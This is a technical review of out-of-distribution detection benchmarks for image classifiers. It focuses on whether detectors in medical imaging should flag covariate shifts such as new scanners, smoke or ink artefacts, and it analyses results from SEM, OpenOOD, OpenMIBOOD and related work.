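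It is less clear that MSP made a mistake here. The classifier is LeNet-5, a small network trained only on white digits on a black background. It may well misread many photographed house numbers, in which case its confidence should be low. Yang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on the shifted digits, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether low confidence was justified.

Their case against the older tests is more convincing. They built a detector from crude statistics of image style, which carry almost no information about what an image shows. In the test without shifted digits, it reached an AUROC of 99.79% on notMNIST and over 99.9% on each of the other five unknown datasets. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on the usual test without being able to recognise a new class.

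### A detector that subtracts style

Yang and colleagues' own detector, SEM, is meant to respond to an image's content and ignore its style. Let $x$ be the features from the last layer of the network, and suppose that they consist of semantic features $x_s$, which describe the content, and non-semantic features $x_n$, which describe the style. If the two are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Dividing by $p(x_n)$ and taking logarithms gives the score:

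$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

A high score means that the image's content is familiar. Suppose an ordinary X-ray has $\log p(x) = -10$ and $\log p(x_n) = -3$, so its score is $-10 - (-3) = -7$. Another X-ray shows equally familiar anatomy with unusual contrast, which lowers both terms by 4, to $-14$ and $-7$. Its score is also $-7$, so the detector treats the two alike.

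Yang and colleagues estimate $p(x)$ by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the last-layer features of the training images. For $p(x_n)$ they use the first layer, which produces maps showing where simple patterns such as edges occur. They take the mean and standard deviation of each map, which discards the position of the patterns but keeps their overall strength. These statistics roughly summarize contrast and texture. They also train the network for ten more epochs to make these statistics more alike for real training images and less alike for artificially altered ones.

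The independence assumption is doubtful for medical images. Without it, the rules of probability give only $p(x) = p(x_s \mid x_n)\,p(x_n)$, and the same subtraction produces

$$\log p(x) - \log p(x_n) = \log p(x_s \mid x_n)$$

This difference measures how typical the content is among images of that style. Suppose half the training X-rays come from portable machines and half from fixed ones, and that 90% of the portable images show COVID but only 10% of the fixed ones do. COVID appears in half of all images, so if it were independent of machine type, every image would get $\log 0.5$, or about $-0.7$. Instead, a COVID case gets $\log 0.9$, about $-0.1$, on a portable machine and $\log 0.1$, about $-2.3$, on a fixed one. The detector would be more likely to reject the COVID case from the fixed machine, although both COVID and fixed machines are common in the training data. Zech and colleagues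 found a milder version of this pattern at Mount Sinai, where two departments used different machines and had different rates of pneumonia.

The subtraction also assumes that the last layer still contains all the style information in the first. A network that has learned to ignore style may have discarded much of it. A very odd style would then lower $\log p(x_n)$ more than $\log p(x)$, and subtracting a large negative number would make the image look more familiar. This may partly explain why SEM does badly on textures. In the test without shifted digits, MSP separates textures from MNIST with an AUROC of 99.34%, compared with 77.26% for SEM.

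Yang and colleagues tested the parts of SEM separately on the full DIGITS benchmark. Near-OOD AUROC was 36.12% for MSP, 87.28% for $\log p(x)$ alone, and 88.47% after subtracting the style term, so nearly all of the improvement over MSP came from the model of last-layer features and the extra training. The style term helped more on far-OOD images, raising AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%, but the style statistics alone reached 72.58%.

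### Results on chest X-rays

For COVID, the classifier learns to identify infection from 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative Spanish X-rays. The table shows AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group. ODIN is a variant of MSP that rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly perturbs the image. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

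| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 21.70% | 29.73% |
| ODIN | 45.65% | 49.24% |
| Energy | 45.47% | 53.20% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.96% | 82.42% |
| SEM | 97.24% | 81.72% |

SEM's near-OOD result is impressive. Given a chest X-ray and either a bone X-ray or a CT image, SEM ranked almost all pairs correctly. MSP did worse than chance, meaning the classifier was usually more confident about the bone X-ray or CT image than about the chest X-ray.

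Yang and colleagues claim that SEM has a large lead on all metrics for far-OOD images, but their table doesn't support this. SEM is slightly behind the Mahalanobis detector in AUROC and well behind in AUPR, a related measure based on precision and recall, at 51.79% against 76.42%. It is ahead in FPR95, where lower is better, at 39.54% against 86.63%, measured here with 95% of the ID images kept. These figures are averages, and SEM's results vary widely between datasets. It detects handwritten digits perfectly, but its AUROC is only 52.50%, barely above chance, when it has to distinguish chest X-rays from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

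We can learn little from these results about how the detectors handle images from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues give no COVID scores without the 375 outside X-rays, and do not state how many Spanish X-rays they tested. As a rough check using the pooling formula, suppose MSP had a near-OOD AUROC of 80% on the Spanish X-rays and got every comparison with an outside X-ray wrong. The pooled score could then be as low as 21.70% only if the test included fewer than 140 Spanish X-rays. That seems unlikely given a collection of almost 5,000, so MSP probably did badly on images from the training source too.

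All 375 outside X-rays show COVID. A classifier that answered "COVID" for every image from another hospital, perhaps because it associated an unfamiliar look with disease, would be right every time on this set but useless in those hospitals. The set includes no healthy patients, so it can't be used to measure how often the classifier raises false alarms. The preprint also doesn't report accuracy on the positive cases. The benchmark therefore requires a detector to accept these predictions without evidence that they are accurate.

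The images to flag also include no unfamiliar chest disease. A hospital would want to know whether the detector catches tuberculosis on an X-ray from a familiar machine, but the near-OOD images show the wrong body part or come from the wrong kind of scanner. The CT images come from a COVID dataset, so at least some of them show a disease that the classifier has a label for. Yang and colleagues count them as a different class because they are CT images, but count X-rays from another machine as the same class.

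### The setting on ImageNet

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, added full-spectrum detection to the OpenOOD benchmark suite. They dropped the medical and digit benchmarks and used ImageNet. The covariate-shifted images come from ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sketches and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs. The images to flag are the same as in the standard test, so the two sets of scores are directly comparable. These are the results for MSP with a standard ResNet-50 classifier:

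| | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD AUROC | 76.02% | 60.79% |
| Far-OOD AUROC | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| Classification accuracy | 76.18% | 54.35% |

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. The best full-spectrum score was 69.66%, from SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. Its classifier was trained with AugMix, a method for making classifiers robust that blends distorted versions of each training image while keeping its label. With ordinary training, SHE scored only 61.21%. AugMix helped MSP much less, adding 2.35 points.

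Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not flagging shifted images. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry picture of a dog something new. Systems also usually withhold predictions on flagged images, or at least mark them as unreliable, so flagging shifted images wastes a classifier's ability to generalise to them. For the same reasons, they criticise PyTorch-OOD, a rival software library, for scoring detectors higher for flagging ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

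Their accuracy figures weaken the second reason. The standard test has 45,000 images, and the full-spectrum test adds about 50,000: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. If accuracy is pooled by image, a fall from 76.18% to 54.35% implies that the classifier is right on only about 35% of the added images. By the rule used for Camelyon17, referring all of them is better than accepting all the predictions whenever an error is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a referral. A warning that the classifier's predictions on these images are unreliable would be correct, even though a person can still recognize the blurry dog.

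Zhang and colleagues count all images with known labels as in-distribution, but their formal definition doesn't justify this. Under this definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. Because the definition covers images and labels jointly, it includes new classes, as they intend. It also includes familiar classes in a style that never occurs in the training data, such as X-rays from a scanner with its own pattern of noise.

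### Whether later work follows it

Many papers count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) do so in *COOkeD* because "the classifier should be able to classify them", and they check whether it can. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 86.37% to 43.92% in the full-spectrum test. They average its predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, and in some versions add a third classifier built on CLIP's features. This raises full-spectrum accuracy to between 75% and 88%, depending on the version, and AUROC from 60.23% with MSP to between 72% and 80%. The case for keeping the shifted images is much stronger at that level of accuracy.

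Detection did not always improve along with classification, though. On the full ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, adding the third classifier raised accuracy from 64.68% to 66.17% but lowered AUROC from 70.77% to 69.05%.

Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, also want detectors that flag new classes but not changes in appearance. They test each shifted version of ImageNet separately, which avoids the problem with pooled scores. Their CLIP-based detector has an average AUROC of 94.56% when ordinary ImageNet is the ID data. This falls to 92.70% with ImageNet-V2, 88.94% with ImageNet-C and 86.76% with ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because classifiers mislabel them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes full-spectrum results for both sizes of ImageNet, and *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses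 shifted images of known classes as ID data in one of its main tests.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) accepts the aim of full-spectrum benchmarks but criticises their design. They vary the style of the known classes without controlling for style differences between known and unknown classes, so it is hard to tell which kind of shift a detector has responded to. The proposed replacement, ImageNet-FS-X, matches the styles of known and unknown classes. A medical equivalent would compare familiar and unfamiliar chest diseases on X-rays from the same set of hospitals.

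Other researchers use the same software for the opposite purpose, so sharing code has not led to agreement on which images a detector should keep. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures how well OpenOOD's detectors, tuned on new classes, detect covariate shifts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also uses OpenOOD's implementations and counts altered versions of ImageNet as images to flag. *TASTE* (2026) evaluates detectors on shifts that include corrupted images of known classes.

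The full-spectrum position has less support in medical imaging. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists covariate shift between centres among the shifts that a detector should identify. It adds that developers can use the flagged images for further training, so rejecting an image now may help the model generalise later. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) uses the same Spanish image bank as the COVID benchmark, but to test whether a detector flags X-rays from a different imaging system. OpenMIBOOD, a later collection of medical benchmarks, also disputes that a detector should ignore a new scanner.

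## A medical benchmark that rewards detecting a new scanner

Researchers were scoring detectors on changes in appearance before full-spectrum benchmarks existed. Hsu and colleagues did so in *Generalized ODIN* (2020) to find out when their method works. In many test sets, the unfamiliar classes also come in an unfamiliar style, so a good score doesn't show which of the two the detector responded to. Hsu and colleagues separated them with DomainNet, which has images of the same categories in several styles, including photographs and sketches. They split the categories into groups A and B. For a classifier trained on photographs of group A, sketches of group A change only the style, and photographs of group B change only the classes. They call the change of style "non-semantic shift" and treat detecting it as a separate task.

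Their detector replaces the classifier's last step. For each class $i$, the network computes

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

where $h_i$ is meant to reflect how well the image fits class $i$, and $g$ whether it comes from the training distribution at all. Training on class labels constrains only the ratio. Multiplying $g(x)$ and every $h_i(x)$ by the same positive number leaves the classifier's output unchanged, so the labels cannot guarantee that $g$ measures what Hsu and colleagues intend. The method does have a practical advantage, which is that they set its parameters using only in-distribution images. Some rival detectors need examples of the inputs they are supposed to catch.

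### The reply to full-spectrum scoring

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extends the OpenOOD software with 14 medical datasets and keeps its four groups of images, including covariate-shifted ID. But it compares each dataset separately with the in-distribution images, and a detector scores well on covariate-shifted ID by flagging those images as out-of-distribution.

They give two reasons. First, separate measurements of detection and generalisation are more informative than a combined score. Second, medical training data are often scarce, or inaccessible for privacy reasons, so a developer may have no way of making a model work on another scanner. Detecting images from that scanner could then be more useful than trying to generalise to them.

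The pooled DIGITS scores make a strong case for separate measurement. Someone who wants a detector to ignore new scanners could also use the separate scores, but would prefer values near 50%. The argument from scarce data is about what hospitals should do, so it needs evidence about the classifier as well as the detector.

### Scanners, smoke and MRI sequences

The MIDOG benchmark uses microscope slides of tumours. The classifier sorts small crops into dividing cells, non-dividing cells that resemble them, and other tissue. Its training, validation and test crops come from 50 slides digitised on one scanner, and the covariate-shifted ID crops come from slides that differ mainly in the scanner used.

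PhaKIR uses video frames from gallbladder operations at one hospital. The classifier identifies the surgical instrument in view or indicates that there is none. The covariate shift is smoke, which surgeons produce when they use heat to stop bleeding. Gutbrod and colleagues grade the smoke as medium if the instrument is still clearly distinguishable and heavy if it is not.

The OASIS-3 classifier learns from T1-weighted brain MRI, a standard scan setting, to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. One covariate-shifted set contains T2-weighted scans, which use a different setting and show tissues with different contrast. The other contains T1-weighted scans from a Siemens Vision machine that Gutbrod and colleagues withheld from training.

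They tested 24 detectors, all of which work with an already trained classifier. The table shows AUROC for flagging covariate-shifted ID images, averaged over the two sets in each benchmark. MDS is the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, and MDSEns is a version that uses many layers of the network. ViM measures how far an image's features extend in directions where the training features barely vary, and combines this with the energy score.

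| Detector | MIDOG: slide scanner | PhaKIR: smoke | OASIS-3: MRI sequence or scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 99.19% | 65.05% | 100.00% |
| ViM | 59.73% | 72.39% | 98.82% |
| MDS | 58.60% | 56.04% | 96.31% |
| MSP | 53.37% | 32.04% | 36.95% |

On OASIS-3, several detectors identify the shifted scans almost perfectly. For the Siemens Vision scans alone, ViM reaches 97.63%, while MSP is close to chance at 54.54%. On MIDOG, only MDSEns performs well, and the next best of the 24 detectors scores 60.26%.

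The smoke results are harder to interpret. MSP has an AUROC of 23.77% on medium smoke, so the classifier was more confident about the smoky frame than the clean one in about three quarters of pairs. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that medium smoke is often subtle and away from the instrument, which the classifier relies on. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one so far below it.

Their appendix suggests another cause. All the clean test frames come from one operation that the classifier never saw in training, while the smoky ones come from five operations, four of which supplied its training data. A smoky frame may therefore show a patient and lighting that the network has already seen. If so, this familiarity makes smoky frames harder to detect, and these AUROCs probably understate how well the detectors respond to smoke. Heavy smoke was still detectable, at 84.43% for MDSEns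 and 81.14% for ViM.

### Why the multi-layer score responds to scanners

A neural network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, and later ones to combinations that help to separate the classes. MDS uses only the features just before the final classification. MDSEns calculates a similar distance at many layers. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the features at layer $\ell$, $\mu_{\ell,c}$ their average over training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_\ell$ their covariance within classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

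$$M_\ell(x) = \min_c \,(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c})^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c})$$

and the abnormality score is a weighted sum over layers, $S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$.

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in features that hardly vary across the training images. Suppose one early feature measures how pink a slide is, with a training mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A slide from another scanner with a value of 0.78 is four standard deviations from the mean, which gives a squared distance of 16. If the training slides had come from several scanners, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the same slide would have a squared distance of 1. A detector built on one scanner's images is therefore likely to be very sensitive to a second scanner. Training on several scanners does not always remove this sensitivity, though. The OASIS-3 training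 scans came from seven scanners, and MDSEns still separated the eighth without error.

Gutbrod and colleagues fit the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression on validation data that include out-of-distribution examples, and they tune all adjustable detectors on images from the near-OOD datasets. In MIDOG, five of the seven near-OOD domains differ from the training slides in scanner or stain as well as in tissue. Weights that favour layers sensitive to colour and texture will separate most of those validation images. The detector that scored 99.19% had therefore already been fitted using slides with a different appearance, although they came from other tumours.

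### The same scanner with a different tumour

MIDOG domains 5 and 7 have no apparent covariate shift. Their slides come from the same institution as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining protocol, but show other types of human tumour. Domain 6a differs from the training slides in tumour, species, scanner and institution.

The last column of the table gives the number of familiar crops that MDSEns flags by mistake when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the crops in that row. Gutbrod and colleagues describe their FPR95 as using a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, but their reported rates are multiples of 1/251 and the test set has 251 familiar crops, so the rates must be shares of familiar crops flagged.

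| MIDOG domain | What differs from training | MDS AUROC | MDSEns AUROC | False alarms, MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Scanner | 56.89% | 98.56% | 9 of 251 |
| 1c | Scanner | 60.31% | 99.82% | 2 of 251 |
| 6a | Tumour, species, scanner, institution | 62.64% | 98.95% | 5 of 251 |
| 5 | Tumour | 63.67% | 71.50% | 211 of 251 |
| 7 | Tumour | 52.45% | 73.78% | 218 of 251 |

Using many layers instead of one adds about 40 points for a new scanner, but only 8 points for domain 5 and 21 for domain 7. To catch nearly all of the domain 5 crops, MDSEns would also have to reject 84% of the familiar ones, which would make it useless for that purpose. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its strong performance depends heavily on covariate shift, and they mark its results as potentially misleading. MDSEns is still the best of the 24 detectors on both domains.

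MDSEns has an average near-OOD AUROC of 91.84% on MIDOG. It averages 99.5% on the five domains that also differ in scanner or stain, but only 72.6% on the two that do not. The other two benchmarks do not allow this comparison. Their near-OOD images include strokes, brain tumours and unfamiliar surgical instruments, but these images come from other collections or, in the case of CT, from another kind of machine. MDSEns separates the stroke scans from the training distribution with an AUROC of 98.47%, but this result does not show whether it would detect a stroke on a scan from a familiar machine.

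This may also help explain why the ranking of detectors changes between medical images and photographs. On near-OOD images, MDSEns averages 96.14% across the medical benchmarks and MSP 53.19%. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, MDSEns gets 54.48% and MSP 76.02%. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which would favour feature-based detectors. A simpler possibility is that the medical near-OOD images were usually taken with different equipment from the training data, while ImageNet's near-OOD sets are ordinary photographs like its training data.

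The crops in domains 2 to 7 have the same three labels as the training crops, because a dividing cell in a melanoma is still labelled as a dividing cell. Gutbrod and colleagues call the change of tumour or species a semantic shift, but no new class appears. MIDOG stands for "mitosis domain generalization", and the data come from a challenge to build models that find dividing cells across such changes. As with Camelyon17, researchers have used data assembled to test generalisation to test rejection instead. If the classifier works well on domain 5, MDSEns does no harm by failing to flag those crops.

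### A detector that never looks at anatomy

Recognising a scanner may not require a neural network. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Frolova, Vasiliuk et al., 2022) describes a detector for CT and MRI that counts how many points in a scan fall into each brightness range, then treats the resulting histogram as a list of features and applies a standard measure such as the Mahalanobis distance. The paper reports an AUROC of 100% in most of its tests and second place in the whole-scan track of a 2022 competition on medical OOD detection.

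Two of the benchmark's test sets mainly isolate a change of equipment. One pairs chest CT collections for outlining lung nodules that come from different scanners. The other pairs MRI collections of the same type of brain tumour, whose only stated differences are scanner and protocol.

A histogram does not record where anything is, so randomly rearranging every point in a brain scan would destroy the anatomy but leave the histogram unchanged. A tumour of 10 cubic centimetres in a brain of 1,200 would change less than 1% of the counts. When a method that uses only the histogram scores almost perfectly, the test sets must differ in their overall distribution of brightness, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a detector can recognise disease. The method's simplicity is an advantage for someone who only wants to know whether the scanner or its settings have changed.

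### Why T2-weighted MRI and CT end up in different groups

OASIS-3 includes CT scans of people from the same study, with the same two possible diagnoses. Gutbrod and colleagues classify the T2-weighted MRI scans as covariate-shifted ID and the CT scans as near-OOD. Neither set introduces a new label, so both would count as covariate-shifted ID under the original OpenOOD categories.

Gutbrod and colleagues are responding to a criticism in the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a classifier trained on X-rays might cope with a low-contrast X-ray but would probably fail on a CT scan. The survey proposes a third category, contextual shift, for cases like the CT scan. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the existing categories and add a rule that a dataset is near-OOD if its differences are "substantial enough to reasonably anticipate unreliable classification performance".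 They apply this rule to CT because shrinkage of the brain, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, is harder to see on CT scans.

T2-weighted scans may not pass the same test. As the brain shrinks, the fluid-filled spaces in it grow. Fluid looks dark on a T1-weighted scan, so a classifier trained on such scans may have learned to look for large dark areas. On a T2-weighted scan those areas are bright, which is good reason to expect unreliable predictions here too. The detector results also give no basis for treating T2-weighted scans differently from CT scans, since ViM and MDS both separate each from the training distribution with an AUROC of 100%.

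The grouping makes more sense as a judgement about the images than about the classifier. A T2-weighted scan shows brain shrinkage clearly enough for a radiologist, or for a model trained on such scans, whereas a CT scan contains less of the relevant information. But the rule refers to classification performance, and a classifier can fail on an image that contains everything needed for the diagnosis. In OpenMIBOOD the grouping affects only the averages and the ranking, because a detector should flag both groups. In a full-spectrum benchmark it would determine whether flagging a T2-weighted scan counts as a success or an error.

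### Does scarce data favour detection?

The scarce-data argument holds only if a developer with too little data to generalise still has enough to detect the shift. This seems true on OASIS-3, where MDS detects the shifted scans with an average AUROC of 96.31%, although it has no settings for Gutbrod and colleagues to tune on outside images. On MIDOG, however, MDS scores 58.60%, and the only detector that works is the one whose weights were fitted with out-of-distribution examples. A developer with no access to other hospitals' slides could not reproduce that result.

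Fitting the weights is still easier than ordinary training because it does not require diagnoses for the outside images. But someone who has the images could also ask a pathologist to label a few. On Camelyon17, moving one slide from the unfamiliar hospital into the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's other slides by about 12 points. A small amount of outside data can therefore also improve generalisation, and OpenMIBOOD does not compare this use with fitting the weights.

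A new scanner may also be easy to recognise without analysing the image. To build the OASIS-3 benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues identified the scanners from the information stored with each scan. A hospital with reliable records could do the same and refer every scan from an unapproved machine. Detectors are more useful where the records are missing or wrong, or where the change, such as smoke, is not recorded.

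The largest gap is that neither the paper nor its appendix reports the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for any covariate-shifted set. Gutbrod and colleagues report it only for in-distribution test images, where it was 81.88% for MIDOG, 80.08% for PhaKIR and 73.65% for OASIS-3. The labels needed to calculate it exist, since annotators marked the dividing cells and instruments, and the brain scans have diagnoses. The benchmark shows that detectors can recognise some of these shifts, but not that rejecting the images would prevent errors.

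The classifier's confidence cannot replace the missing accuracy figures. On MIDOG, MSP's AUROC of 53.37% means that the classifier was almost as confident about crops from new scanners as about familiar ones. It might have generalised well or been confidently wrong. There is evidence of overconfidence elsewhere in the benchmark. When the PhaKIR classifier labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79.07% on familiar images and 94.04% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The brain-scan classifier was also usually more confident on T2-weighted scans than on the T1-weighted scans it was trained for, with an AUROC of 19.36%. A detector such as ViM would prevent many confident mistakes if the classifier's accuracy on T2-weighted scans is poor, which one additional F1 score would have shown.

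Detecting a change of appearance can be useful even if the classifier still works well on the changed images. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, want to find faults in imaging equipment, and object that definitions based on a classifier's errors don't help when the goal is to find the fault itself. Their detector blurs an image to get a coarse version $x_L$, subtracts this from the original to isolate the fine detail $x_H$, and estimates $\log p(x_H \mid x_L)$. It flags fine detail that is unusual given the coarse version. SEM, the full-spectrum detector that subtracts style, is meant to discard roughly the information that this method keeps.

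Dividing images into coarse content and fine appearance would need care in medicine. Viviers and colleagues test this division on photographs with artificial corruptions, and define covariate shift as a change in fine detail while the coarse content stays about the same. Tiny specks of calcium on a mammogram can be a sign of cancer, but they are fine detail, so under this definition their presence could count as a problem with the equipment.

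## Artefacts and wrong image types that keep the label but hide the evidence

The case for classifying another hospital's images assumes that they still show the evidence needed for a diagnosis, which is not always true. A dermatologist may have drawn on the skin around a mole before photographing it, a pacemaker may lie across a chest X-ray, or a technician may have overexposed the image. None of this changes the patient's disease, and the model has a label for it, so under a rule based only on labels the detector should keep all of these images, even though some may no longer show enough to make the diagnosis.

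### Changed appearance and lost information

Suppose ink covers part of a skin lesion. Let $x'$ be the inked photograph, and let $x$ be a photograph that the camera might have taken of the same skin without the ink. If the position of the ink depends only on what the skin looks like, then

$$P(y \mid x') = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid x')$$

The sum runs over every clean photograph that fits what is still visible. Suppose lesions with an irregular edge are malignant 90% of the time, those with a smooth edge 10% of the time, and the two are equally common. When the edge is visible, the best possible classifier is right on 90% of lesions. If ink covers the whole edge, the lesion could be either kind, and the probability of malignancy is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1$, or 50%. Every photograph keeps its label because the biopsy results have not changed, but no classifier can be right more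 than half the time.

The referral rule used for Camelyon17 also works for single images. A clinic that considers an error five times as bad as a referral should refer any image with more than a 20% chance of error. It would accept a prediction for the clean photograph but refer the inked one, however good its model was.

A new scanner can change every pixel without causing this problem. If it darkens each X-ray by a fixed amount and no grey value drops to black, only one original fits each new image. The sum has a single term, and the diagnosis is as certain as before. A classifier trained on the old scanner may still fail, but developers can fix that. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* describes scanner and protocol differences in this way, and notes that pre-trained models often adapt well to them because the images share low-level structure. Many real changes fall in between.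 A lower-resolution scanner, for example, loses some detail, which may matter for a small nodule but not for an enlarged heart.

The strict definition of covariate shift allows both cases, because $P(Y \mid X)$ can be 50% in both training and use. In their 2024 survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Zesheng Hong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for instance from noise, and more training can't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more training data can supply. Ink over the edge of a lesion adds aleatoric uncertainty, while a darker X-ray adds only epistemic uncertainty.

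### Ink on skin photographs

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Harry Anthony and colleagues use images with hidden evidence to argue against the full-spectrum position. They write that a covariate shift can hide, distort or remove the visual cues needed for a reliable clinical decision, and that the model may still be confident. They want the detector to flag such an image even if the prediction is correct. In the example above, half the predictions for inked lesions would be correct, but only by luck.

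They admit that the boundary between robustness and rejection is "not universally defined", so they set their own for the experiments. For real covariate shift, they count an image as out-of-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training images but contains a naturally occurring artefact that the training images lack. They leave out images from a new device or hospital, because the records stored with an image can identify those. So although they defend rejecting some covariate-shifted images, they don't test images from another hospital.

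Anthony and colleagues say that nobody can define an absolute boundary in advance, since this would presuppose a perfect detector. That seems wrong. A biopsy defines whether a lesion is malignant even though no classifier can tell perfectly from a photograph, and a panel of dermatologists could similarly define which photographs are unreadable. The boundary Anthony and colleagues chose depends on whether an artefact is present, regardless of how much it hides, so a dot of ink in the corner counts the same as a line through the lesion.

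Their main experiment uses ISIC, a public collection of skin images. They trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions on about 25,000 images without ink, rulers or colour charts, and labelled the artefacts in the remaining images by colour. They then ran 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, including benchmarks that use these images. The table shows AUROC for separating images with artefacts from clean ones. "Lesion-like" artefacts are red ink and red, orange or yellow charts. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the most similar training images.

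| Detector | Lesion-like ink | Other ink | Lesion-like charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 76.98% | 63.64% | 96.71% | 95.40% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.68% | 70.10% | 91.33% | 90.61% |
| MSP | 69.83% | 68.74% | 57.45% | 55.37% |

Most detectors were better at finding artefacts similar in colour to the lesion. The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. When the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's, detectors that use the network's internal features lost 7.1 points on average, and those based on its confidence lost 1.5. This is probably because a Mahalanobis detector gives little weight to features that vary widely across the training images. In the layer that Anthony and colleagues examined, the features most sensitive to the artefact's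 colour tended to vary widely, so even a very odd colour might add little to the score.

The ink result rests on few images, since only 22 photographs had red ink alone. The charts provide a better-controlled test. When Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the lesion-like charts black and left the rest of each image unchanged, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.71% to 93.77%, so the effect seems real but much smaller than the ink figures suggest. The absolute scores are also optimistic, because the team picked each detector's best settings separately for each type of artefact, and a clinic doesn't know in advance which artefacts its images will contain.

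The colour effect matters to the dispute about rejection because purple ink hides as much skin as red ink. If the score depends on the colour, it can't be a good measure of how much evidence is missing.

Anthony and colleagues also report the classifier's accuracy on the images a detector should flag, which OpenMIBOOD does not. Accuracy was about 20 points lower with purple ink than on clean images, and about 9 points lower with black ink. This is a good reason to be wary of the classifier's predictions on inked photographs, but it doesn't show that the evidence was gone. The ink may have covered part of the lesion, or it may have misled a network trained on images without ink. The lesions may also have been harder to classify even without ink, since clinicians tend to mark the ones that worry them.

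The other artefacts in the study probably hid little. Anthony and colleagues left out charts that filled 10% or more of the image, because detectors found those easily whatever their colour. For the chest X-ray test, they added plain squares covering 1% of the image, not real pacemakers or tubes, to X-rays that a classifier was sorting into "enlarged heart" and "no finding". A square that small would rarely stop anyone from judging the size of a heart. The software they used to outline lesions and charts could also measure how much of each lesion an artefact covers, which would show whether accuracy falls as more of the lesion is covered.

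### Three ways of sorting unsuitable images

Other researchers have tried to decide which inputs to reject by listing kinds of unsuitable input. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) start from the principle that a safe system should withhold a diagnosis on cases outside its validated expertise. They distinguish three kinds of input: images unrelated to the task (such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest model), incorrectly prepared images, and images of conditions missing from the training data. *DIAGNOSE* (2022) has a similar list but puts images taken from a different angle in a separate category.

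Hong and colleagues object that sorting images by label alone would require an X-ray model to read CT scans. This criticism led Gutbrod and colleagues to group CT apart from T2-weighted MRI. Hong and colleagues define contextual shift as any change in modality (the type of imaging, such as X-ray or CT) or body part, and they would reject such images "without any hesitation". They still class changes in view, image quality, protocol and patient group as covariate shift, and recommend that developers vary all of these in the training data so that the model learns to cope with them.

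*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark around a classifier that grades brain tumours on MRI. Of the 155 in-distribution test scans, 80 come from a hospital in Bern that is not in the main collection. The detector should accept these scans and flag those with simulated faults such as motion and noise. This benchmark comes close to separating a change of hospital from damage to the evidence. The table compares it with the other two schemes.

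| Input | Cao and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred or noisy image | Incorrectly prepared | Covariate shift | Flag |
| Different view of the same body part | Incorrectly prepared | Covariate shift | Flag |
| Child, when the model learned from adults | Incorrectly prepared | Covariate shift | Flag |
| CT, when the model learned from another modality | Unrelated | Contextual shift | Flag |
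| Same type of scan from another hospital | Incorrectly prepared, if the protocol differs | Covariate shift, if the protocol differs | Keep |

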